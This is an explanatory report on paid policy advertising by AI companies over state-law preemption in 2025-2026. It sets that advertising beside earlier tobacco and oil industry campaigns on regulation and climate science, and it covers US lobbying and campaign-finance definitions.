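# How AI companies advertise their own regulatory proposals to the public

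## What policy advertising is and how it differs from other lobbying

Policy advertising is paid communication to the public that argues for or against a law or regulation. Tobacco, oil and internet companies used it before AI developers did. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors committed tens of millions of dollars to it in the United States, some in a company's own name and much of it through separate groups.

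*Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (The New York Times, 2026) describes one such advertisement, which began running in northern New Jersey on 23 February 2026. Public First Action, an advocacy group that takes money from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid for the $300,000 campaign. The advertisement opened with photographs of AI-generated women smiling on social media beside AI-generated headlines, and warned that Congress could leave residents vulnerable to harm from AI. It asked viewers to tell their representative in the House, Josh Gottheimer, to vote against a bill that would block states from creating protections against AI scams. Gottheimer is the Democratic co-chair of a new House commission on AI, and the group tried to win his support by telling viewers he could ensure that AI "serves us, not the other way around".

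The ad was about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption is the central dispute in American AI policy because several states have passed AI laws and Congress mostly has not. New York's RAISE Act sets reporting requirements and penalties for AI companies, and Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that brought it closer to a California law, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. In November 2025 a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a renewed attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing such laws. In announcing their letter, the North Carolina Department of Justice (2025) said Congress had enacted no comprehensive protections of its own, which left state law as the main defence. That was still so in late 2026, by which time preemption had become an election issue. Writing from the campaign trail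 that September, Perriello (2026) likened preemption to the North American trade agreement of the 1990s in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*.

Neither side rejects a federal law in principle. Public First Action has fought preemption, but Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead its network, told the reporter of the article on Lieu's site that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a political network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that network argues for a national approach to standards and safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much a federal law must contain before it overrides state laws, and about whether Congress may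 stop states from regulating AI in the meantime.

### Product advertising, lobbying and election advertising

Product advertising aims to sell something, while policy advertising benefits its sponsor only through a law or the absence of one. The sponsor may share that benefit with every other firm in the industry. The two kinds of advertising can look alike on screen. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that when Leading the Future set up Build American AI, an offshoot for issue advertising, its leaders told the outlet they would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". A thirty-second film on that theme could serve a campaign for lighter rules without mentioning legislation.

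Direct lobbying is contact with legislators or officials to influence a law or rule, and the public sees little of it. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put spending on AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reached new highs in federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Grassroots lobbying has the same aim but works by persuading the public to press legislators or officials. The IRS, the federal tax agency, distinguishes the two by audience, and counts a communication as either kind only if it refers to legislation and reflects a view on it.

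A Treasury regulation gives the most exact version of the test. It applies to charities that have chosen a particular way of measuring their lobbying, so it does not bind a group like Public First Action, but it is a useful yardstick. Under eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, the online text of the rule, a message to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages the audience to act. There are four ways to meet the last condition:

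- telling people to contact a legislator
- giving a legislator's address or telephone number
- supplying a petition or postcard
- naming a legislator who will vote on the bill as an opponent, as undecided, as the audience's own representative or as a member of the committee that will consider it

The New Jersey ad appears to meet all three conditions, as does a Massachusetts campaign by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The campaign asked constituents to call Representative Lori Trahan and sign a petition against a ban on state AI laws, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

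Policy advertising includes much that the Treasury rule does not count as grassroots lobbying. In one of the rule's examples, a newsletter article praises a pending tax bill and recommends its passage, but it is not grassroots lobbying because it doesn't ask readers to do anything. (Some paid mass-media ads about highly publicised bills are presumed to be grassroots lobbying under a special provision.) In another example, a pamphlet includes a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, but the coupon says only "I support a drug-free America". This isn't grassroots lobbying either, because nobody associates the phrase with a particular bill. An ad that asked people to tell Congress they support "AI safeguards" would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason, even if it was expensive and plainly came from a company with a bill in mind.

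Election advertising tries to elect or defeat a candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, looks for "express advocacy", which means either explicit words such as "Smith for Congress" or a message that a reasonable person could read only as a call to elect or defeat someone. The sponsor's intention is irrelevant, according to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*. In February 2026 the Democratic arm of Public First Action's network spent $450,000 supporting Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan who favours AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). This was election spending, even if it also helped the cause of AI regulation.

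Many ads promote both legislation and a politician. On 12 February 2026 Public First Action launched an ad in Tennessee supporting two bills, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) compared it with ads that an allied committee ran in Nebraska to support the campaign of Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. The Nebraska ads promoted a candidate, while the Tennessee ad promoted legislation but also encouraged viewers to think well of Blackburn. In July Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails for AI, including more than $7 million of advertising that featured four members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.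 One of the four was Byron Donalds. Leading the Future, which is on the other side of the preemption dispute, had already directed $5 million towards his campaign for governor of Florida.

Federal law can still cover an ad that names a candidate without urging a vote if it runs shortly before an election. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines an "electioneering communication" as a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a clearly identified federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and that at least 50,000 people in the relevant district or state can receive. Sponsors who spend more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report them. New Jersey held its primary on 2 June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, so an ad about Gottheimer in February fell outside the window. The same ad on television in mid-May,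 with Gottheimer on the ballot, would have fallen inside it. An online-only ad would not have counted in either month.

### Three routes for the money, and what a viewer can learn

The simplest approach is own-name advertising, in which the company that pays for the ad appears as its sponsor. Viewers then know whose interest is at stake and can give the message less weight, but they can't tell from the company's name what its lobbyists are asking for in private.

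The second route is a funded group, a separate organisation that advertises under its own name with money from companies or their executives. Where the FEC's rules on sponsor notices apply, the ad must give the full name of whoever paid for it and a way to reach them. The group counts as the payer, and the notice need not list its funders. Viewers could not tell from names like Public First Action and Build American AI that an AI developer or a venture capital firm was involved.

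Funded groups come mainly in two legal forms. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the US tax code, is a tax-exempt organisation that promotes "social welfare". It may lobby without limit so long as the lobbying serves that purpose, and it may campaign for candidates so long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The public generally cannot see who its donors are (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress). The tax agency decides case by case whether campaigning is a group's primary activity, weighing its spending, staff time and other circumstances. Some courts have read the statute more strictly than the agency does, and Congress has for years barred the agency from spending money on a clearer rule.

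A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions to spend on elections, but may not give money to candidates or parties. The 2010 *Citizens United* decision and the related *SpeechNow* case made super PACs possible. Super PACs must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money may stay hidden. For example, a 501(c)(4) group can give to a super PAC, which then reports the group as its donor.

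Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* identifies Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) group that passes money to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican, though the Times called it "a super PAC operation". Anthropic was the group's only publicly disclosed donor and had stipulated that its money could not go towards influencing federal elections. Transformer therefore reasoned that at least $5.5 million sent to the super PACs must have come from other donors, whose identities outsiders could not check.

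Leading the Future is a super PAC that reports all its donors, but it funds a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, that doesn't have to disclose its own. The super PAC's donors include OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife, who gave in a personal capacity. OpenAI maintains that it is staying out of the midterm elections, so readers of the filings have to judge how far Brockman's spending on AI politics can be treated as separate from the company.

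The third route is a ballot committee, which raises and spends money to pass or defeat a measure that the public votes on directly. OpenAI has used this route in California for a measure on children and chatbots. State law governs these committees, so what viewers can find out about who paid for an ad depends on the state. The Treasury rule treats voters as the legislature for ballot measures, so an ad that urges them to vote yes counts as direct lobbying rather than grassroots lobbying.

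### Why a company would address the public

A company that can afford lobbyists already has access to legislators. Lobbyists can explain a bill, but they are a poor source of evidence about what voters want, and legislators know who pays them. Telephone calls from a few hundred constituents are better evidence, which is why the New Jersey and Massachusetts campaigns each targeted a single member of the House with influence over AI legislation. It is hard to establish whether this pressure works. In March 2026, about a month after the New Jersey ad first ran, Gottheimer criticised a White House proposal for a national AI framework as a half-measure and said that preemption made sense only if a truly comprehensive federal standard replaced what the states had built. His position suited Public First Action very well, but nothing in the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White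 House AI Framework* connects it to the ad, and he may have held it already.

A campaign can also build goodwill toward AI, which benefits companies more slowly. People who associate AI with jobs and medical advances will be less receptive to a legislator who proposes to restrain it. The promise to highlight AI's opportunities belongs to this kind of campaign.

Advertising can also shape which questions people think a law is about. The New Jersey ad presented preemption, a fairly dry matter of federal and state powers, as a question of scams and of whether families come before "Big Tech's bottom line". Public First Action told Axios that it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, and it sent candidates a questionnaire on subjects such as child protection, whistleblowers and effects on the workforce. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second donation to the group in July, it said one purpose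 was to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". Anthropic also had a defensive motive. When it explained its first donation, it complained that vast resources were flowing to political organisations on the other side.

### Regulatory capture and five questions

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. A company can cause it by blocking a rule or by asking for one, such as a rule that a large firm can easily afford to follow but a small competitor cannot.

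Both AI networks face suspicion on this score. Critics have suggested that Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its business, according to Citation Needed, a publication that tracks money in politics. The suspicion alone settles little, since a rule can profit its sponsor and protect the public as well. It becomes easier to test when one puts the same five questions to each campaign:

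1. Who paid? The answer has to include the donors behind a group as well as the name on the screen.
2. What was proposed? "Safeguards" and "a federal standard" are slogans that could describe a strict law or a nearly empty one, so the text of a bill matters more than the script of an ad.
3. Who would gain if the proposal became law, and who would bear the cost?
4. Did the sponsor's public and private positions match? Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of calling for a federal standard in public while it fights regulation outright in private. The charge comes from a rival, and it takes lobbying records or draft bills to test it.
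5. What was disclosed, and did the sponsor reveal any more than the law required? Asked about its other donors, Public First Action declined to comment as a matter of general policy.

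## How tobacco companies advertised on regulation, 1954 to 2009

Cigarette makers' public message about regulation changed almost completely between 1954 and 2009. In 1954 they promised to conduct their own research into the dangers of smoking. In 1998 they bought commercials against a bill that would have put cigarettes under federal control, and two years later the largest of them, Philip Morris, began asking for federal regulation. Lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers, so historians can compare what executives told the public with what they wrote to one another.

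### The Frank Statement of 1954

In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives believed their industry's existence was at stake, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations" in a memo of 24 December. They also agreed not to try to win customers by hinting that their own cigarettes were less risky than their rivals', as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

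On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement, in 448 newspapers in 258 cities, reaching an estimated 43 million people. The presidents of cigarette companies and of growers' and warehouse associations signed it. They acknowledged that "doctors of professional standing" had conducted the recent experiments on mice, but maintained that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," they wrote. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate closely with public health officials. They also pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", which the new committee would spend under a scientist of "unimpeachable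 integrity" and an advisory board with no stake in the cigarette industry.

The advertisement mentioned no bill, so it is policy advertising only in a loose sense. It still mattered to regulation, because legislators have a reason to wait if an industry is already paying for impartial research. In 1972 a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described the strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought it had worked in litigation and "on the political front" but was failing as public relations.

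The trial judge in the government's later lawsuit found that by 1954 the companies had already "documented a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 papers on smoking and cancer and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. But a lawyer for the industry recalled that many of its officials expected the charge to prove false, so some of the men who signed may have believed what they signed. That excuse grew weaker over time. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The companies still called the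 question open for another four decades.

The research committee was less independent than the companies had promised. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that Hill & Knowlton ran it from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the committee funded said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

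The companies were open about their role in the Frank Statement but hid it in some of their later organisations. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund work on secondhand smoke, and its influential papers did not disclose the connection to the industry. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco also funded Indoor Air International, which presented itself as a learned society. A law firm processed all its bills to avoid a direct link to the companies, according to the Department of Justice.

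### What the court found, and the advertisements it ordered

In 1999 the federal government sued the major manufacturers and two of their joint organisations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law best known from cases against organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the defendants had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had suppressed research, promoted "light" cigarettes as safer, and falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that secondhand smoke is harmful, that nicotine is addictive, and that they manipulated nicotine delivery and marketed to young people. The government failed to prove one claim, that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

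The penalties were light. During the trial, an appeals court had decided that the racketeering law didn't allow the government to take the companies' past profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the trial court's final ruling as largely a moral victory.

The companies argued on appeal that the First Amendment protected their statements, as did a doctrine that shields attempts to persuade the legislature or the executive. The D.C. Circuit rejected both defences in 2009 because neither covers deliberate falsehoods, and the companies had lied about facts. The court distinguished this conduct from "sincere attempts to persuade", so the ruling leaves companies free to campaign for whatever law suits them.

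Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, in effect advertisements against their earlier advertising. Appeals delayed the statements for eleven years. In 2015 the appeals court removed an introduction stating that a federal court had found that the companies deliberately deceived the public, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2015). The statements began to run on 24 November 2017, in more than 50 newspapers over four months and on television for a year, as the Department of Justice announced in *Tobacco Companies to Begin Issuing Court-Ordered Statements in Tobacco Racketeering Suit* (2017). Signs in nearly 200,000 shops followed in October 2023, after 16 years of resistance in court by the count in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

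The US Tobacco Atlas' *Advances in Tobacco Control* puts national exposure to the newspaper and television statements at 40.6%, with lower exposure among the groups most at risk of tobacco use. In a follow-up study, smokers who saw more of the statements were more likely to say they intended to quit, but no more likely to say they had tried.

### The 1998 campaign against the McCain bill

By the late 1990s, casting doubt on the science was no longer a promising theme for tobacco advertisements. The share of Americans who told the polling firm Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer had risen from 41% in January 1954 to 92% in September 1999.

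In 1997 Philip Morris and the other large manufacturers agreed with state attorneys general on a settlement that would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited authority over tobacco. The settlement needed approval from Congress, but in 1998 the Senate instead took up a more restrictive bill sponsored by John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona. According to McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, the bill would have let the FDA take whatever steps it thought necessary to protect the public from tobacco. It would also have raised the price of a pack by $1.10 over five years.

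The companies withdrew from the negotiations and ran a national advertising campaign, which cost about $40 million according to press reports. Their commercials attacked the bill as a tax on working people and a gift to big government, and had little to do with health. The tax charge had some substance, since smokers would have paid the higher prices and American smokers earn less on average than non-smokers. But the companies had their own reasons to oppose the bill, which would have brought much broader FDA powers and less protection from lawsuits than they had negotiated in 1997.

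On 17 June 1998 the bill's supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed, and the bill died. No one can say how many of the missing votes were due to the campaign. Senators had also burdened the bill with amendments on tax cuts and illegal drugs, and many Republicans disliked its cost anyway.

### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

In October 1998, four months after the Senate vote, Philip Morris began to discuss a new policy on regulation. Landman, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch, describes a confidential paper in which Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, recommended that Philip Morris advocate FDA regulation as a way to maintain the status quo.

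In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, on the grounds that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued to block the move, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began to publicise its support for regulation. The ruling had improved its bargaining position, because any FDA authority over cigarettes would now have to come from a new statute, which the company could help to write.

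McDaniel and Malone, of the University of California, San Francisco, searched Philip Morris's released papers to find out why the company supported FDA regulation. About 3,000 of the 18,000 documents they found were relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001. They concluded that the company was mainly trying to repair its reputation. In the late 1990s nearly half of Americans viewed Philip Morris unfavourably, which hurt its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a poll the company commissioned in March 2001, the proportion of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

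That month Steve Parrish, the senior vice-president for corporate affairs, explained the policy to the board as part of a plan to have Philip Morris regarded as a normal, legitimate company. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a future Democratic one. They had lawsuits to consider too, and Philip Morris cited its support for regulation in its defence against the government's racketeering case, as proof that it had changed its conduct.

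Philip Morris gave the public a different selection of reasons for its position on regulation. Before saying much about that position, the company tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups, and participants found business reasons more believable than ethical ones. It therefore adopted "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, along with the need to ensure that only informed adults chose to smoke. The company admitted to a commercial motive, which was probably genuine, but left out the effect on its image and its lawsuits.

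### What it said in public and what it sought in private

Philip Morris said it wanted "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. It gave few details until March 2001, when it posted a white paper on its website. By then its law firm had written several drafts of model legislation, and the company had given members of Congress wording for bills.

The white paper omitted one of Philip Morris's main demands, which was to keep the preemption clause in a 1965 law. The clause prevented states from requiring their own warning labels on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as also blocking some kinds of lawsuits against the industry. In 2000, aides to Senator Bill Frist drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed the clause. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill with such a provision.

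Philip Morris's public account of the legislation was also misleading. In June 2001 Parrish told The Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill by Representative Tom Davis and did not back it. McDaniel and Malone found that the company's public relations firm, BSMG, appeared to have prepared talking points, an opinion article and a letter seeking co-sponsors for Davis to use. Two months later Berlind acknowledged to a trade newspaper that the company preferred the Davis bill and a similar one by Frist. A BSMG executive objected in an email, "I would still not concede the obvious".

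Philip Morris ran most of this campaign without paid advertisements. It placed articles by its executives in newspapers, met editorial boards and wrote to retailers, suppliers and state officials. It sent 130,000 tobacco farmers a newsletter on the benefits of FDA regulation. In three months its field teams met representatives of 650 organisations, from chambers of commerce to grocers' associations, and asked them to contact Congress or write to local papers. This was indirect grassroots lobbying, since the organisations would have spoken in their own names. A fifth of them supported the company's position and more than half were neutral or uncommitted.

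Polling helped Philip Morris present its position as the sensible middle ground. One survey first made registered voters choose between two extremes. 53% agreed that the tobacco industry needed no further regulation, and 41% that the government should regulate it nearly out of existence. The pollsters then offered a compromise close to the company's proposal, and 70% accepted it. Anyone who had just been made to pick an extreme would be inclined to accept a compromise. Lobbyists used such figures to persuade Democrats that voters wanted a pragmatic solution.

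### The rivals' objection and the health groups' answer

Other cigarette companies opposed the bills that Philip Morris favoured, and Philip Morris staff internally regarded this as useful. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition would keep the effort from looking pro-tobacco. SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* also quotes a memo that presented FDA regulation as a chance to look better than competitors.

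Philip Morris's rivals, including R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, had a serious argument that the legislation would protect Marlboro, the Philip Morris brand with about 40% of the American market. Smokers already knew Marlboro, while smaller brands needed advertising to win them over, so limits on marketing would tend to freeze market shares with Marlboro in the lead. Requiring FDA approval for new products would have a similar effect. Opponents nicknamed the legislation the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Their complaint fits the economic theory that regulation can raise rivals' costs.

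The internal papers give this charge only limited support. McDaniel and Malone traced the policy mainly to concerns about image and litigation, and the memo on SourceWatch is about reputation. Still, a law can entrench the market leader even if the leader asked for it for other reasons.

In 2001 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected to the Davis bill because it barred the FDA from ordering changes that made cigarettes unpalatable. They feared that companies would use any fall in smoking as evidence that the FDA had spoiled the taste. But in 2004 the same four groups supported a new bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, as did Philip Morris. According to Givel (2005), the groups argued that the bill would "protect kids and save lives" by letting the FDA restrict advertising, require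 disclosure of health dangers and make products less harmful. On this view, the marketing limits were worth having even if they helped Marlboro, because they would also make it harder to recruit new smokers. When a Philip Morris executive said the company had "partnered" with the groups, they wrote to demand that it stop using the word.

Many researchers remained wary. Malone warned in a UCSF (2005) press release against any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company". One reason for concern was that 63% of Americans in Philip Morris's own polling agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. She and McDaniel also thought it likely that the company had known the 2004 bill would fail, and so risked nothing by supporting it. They had no documents to prove this, since the archive then held none from 2004. Philip Morris went on supporting the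 legislation until it passed, which counts against the idea.

### What the 2009 Act did

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed the Senate 79 to 17, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2009. The table compares the Act with the terms Philip Morris sought around 2001, as McDaniel and Malone reported them.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the Act provided |
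|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state law | Keep the clause of 1965 | Kept most of it, but let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising |
| Nicotine and taste | No power to remove all nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing | No power to cut nicotine to zero, but power to reduce it, with no exception for taste |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Text and colour pictures on half of the front and back |
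| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned them unless the FDA approves the claim |
| Cigarettes sold as less risky | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge them by the effect on the whole population, including people who might otherwise quit |

Philip Morris kept most of the preemption clause and a guarantee that nicotine would not be eliminated entirely. It lost on warnings, "light" labels and the test for safer cigarettes. The company ended up backing a considerably stricter law than it had first sought, partly because health groups had rejected the earlier bills.

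After the law passed, Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard also tried to use it in court, although two of the three had opposed it. They argued that it removed any reasonable likelihood of further fraud and so undercut the orders against them in the racketeering case. The appeals court disagreed, according to the Department of Justice.

The effect of the 2009 Tobacco Control Act on health is hard to measure. About one in five American adults smoked in 2009 and about one in nine in 2022, but other changes may have contributed to the decline. Congress had raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack shortly before the Act passed, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. Parts of the Act were also weaker than they appeared. It banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour, and lawsuits by tobacco companies kept the picture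 warnings off packs for more than a decade.

Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes in 2009 and still did ten years later, as its rivals had predicted. But its share had been much the same for a decade before the Act, so the law may have made little difference. Even if the law did protect Marlboro, it did not obviously harm the public. Health officials want higher cigarette prices and lower sales, which are the usual reasons weak competition hurts consumers. The ban on "light" labels was worth having whatever Philip Morris hoped to gain from the law, because it ended a deception that the court had condemned.

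## How oil companies advertised on climate policy, from Mobil's newspaper columns to the carbon tax

Oil companies advertised their political opinions well before climate change became a political issue. Mobil, one of the largest American producers, bought space for its views in The New York Times almost every week from the early 1970s. In the 1990s it used that space to cast doubt on climate science. Its successor, ExxonMobil, later gave money to a campaign for a federal carbon tax. This funding is the closest precedent for AI companies that ask the public to support rules for their own industry.

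### Mobil's columns in The New York Times

In 1970 The New York Times began to publish outside opinion on the page opposite its editorials, and it sold the bottom-right quarter of that page to advertisers. Herbert Schmertz, Mobil's head of public affairs, filled the space with short essays. Accounts differ on when he started. The Nation's *Why Are ‘The New York Times’ and ‘The Washington Post’ Producing Ads* gives October 1970, while *Put Your Money Where the Kids Are* (Henderson, 2025) gives mid-1971. By January 1972 a Mobil essay was appearing nearly every Thursday. The one from 13 January had a bold headline, 11 paragraphs and no picture, according to the Brunswick Group, a public relations firm, and only the large Mobil logo identified it as an advertisement. This format is known in the trade as the advertorial, and researchers have since run experiments on whether labels help readers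 recognise oil companies' advertorials.

Each slot cost about $3,500. Around 1980, the Hartford Courant put Schmertz's total budget at $21 million a year, of which $6 million went to issue advertising and much of the rest to public television and the arts. "Everything we did was organized as if it was one big political campaign," he said in a 1991 interview that The Nation later published.

Mobil used the columns to defend oil company profits and attack national energy policy. During the oil crisis of 1973–74 it ran advertorials in 103 newspapers. Some gave families tips on saving fuel and also blamed the pollution controls on new cars for wasting petrol. Others had nothing to do with oil, such as one about Sesame Street's need for private funding. After it ran, California schoolchildren sent Mobil's chairman letters and a cheque for the 1,334 pennies they had collected.

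Critics noticed that the advertising tended to coincide with votes. At a Senate hearing in 1974, the Media Access Project, a public interest group, presented documents that matched the dates of oil industry ads to the industry's campaigns for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, more offshore drilling and an end to price controls. In 1976 Mobil advertised in more than a hundred papers while Congress considered a bill to break up the big oil companies. The bill failed. Brulle (2019) found a similar pattern in later decades, when major oil companies' promotional spending depended mostly on how much attention the media and Congress were paying to climate change.

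Mobil thought the columns worked. An in-house review, posted by the archive Climate Files, credited them with a "substantial change" in the newspaper's own editorial positions on energy. But Mobil's reviewers had every reason to flatter the programme, and American opinion on price controls and regulation moved the same way in those years without Mobil's help. *Money well spent* (Cooper, 2004) provides better evidence, from a controlled experiment with a real ExxonMobil advertorial. Readers of the advertorial came to think its subject was more important, but their opinion of the sponsor didn't change.

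Mobil ran its newspaper columns as advertisements under its own name, so any reader who saw the logo knew who had paid. The dispute that followed was over whether Mobil believed what it printed.

### What the companies knew about climate change

Exxon, which began a climate research programme in the late 1970s, merged with Mobil in 1999. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, the Harvard historians of science Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what the companies wrote about climate change for different readers. They focused on advertorials because these reached millions of people and came straight from the company. Mobil, and then ExxonMobil, bought about a quarter of the advertorials on the Times opinion page, at a discounted price of roughly $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

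Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents and coded each one for whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, and that it was serious. They also recorded doubts that anyone could solve the problem at an acceptable cost. They treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, the years in which the United Nations' climate panel first reached each conclusion.

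| Type of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Of those, acknowledged it | Of all documents, doubted that the problem was solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials in The New York Times | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

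Twenty-one of the 26 advertorials that took a position on the cause of warming (81%) expressed doubt. In 1997 Mobil wrote that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil". In 2000 ExxonMobil published "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, a part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use of his data "very misleading" because the data did not represent the planet as a whole. None of the advertorials mentioned the financial risk that climate policy would leave fossil fuels unsellable in the ground, though 24 of the other documents touched on it.

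The 80% figure for internal documents depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61% both acknowledged and doubted it. Nearly all of them date from before 1990, when the science was unsettled. In 1982, for example, Exxon staff estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet. The study therefore doesn't show that Exxon withheld a settled conclusion in the early 1980s, and Supran and Oreskes reject the popular charge that it suppressed its research.

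The case is much stronger for the late 1990s. In 1997 alone, two years after the UN panel had found a human influence on the climate, Mobil ran nine advertorials that expressed doubt. A 1995 primer that Mobil helped write for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, had also rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil disputed the study for years, and in 2020 its vice-president for research and development, Vijay Swarup, published a critique in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarizes his main points. The strongest is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Most of the internal documents and scientific papers were Exxon's, while the advertorials before the merger were Mobil's, so the study's main comparison is partly between one company's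 documents and another's advertising.

In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered the objection by citing a 1983 Mobil status report. Mobil's staff wrote in it that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that if the public became alarmed, "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use might be established". ExxonMobil also continued to advertise doubt after the merger, as in "Unsettled Science". These points answer most of the objection, though there is less evidence about what Mobil knew than about what Exxon knew.

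Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3% of Mobil's advertorials in the Times and drew them from a collection compiled by Greenpeace, which was campaigning against the company. Supran and Oreskes replied that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so a small sample was inevitable. They then searched newspaper archives for more and examined 1,448 advertisements. *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) reported that, of the advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged human-caused warming. Over all years the figures were 51% and 38%. These results were somewhat less one-sided than the original 81% and 12%, but the advertising still differed widely from the scientific papers.

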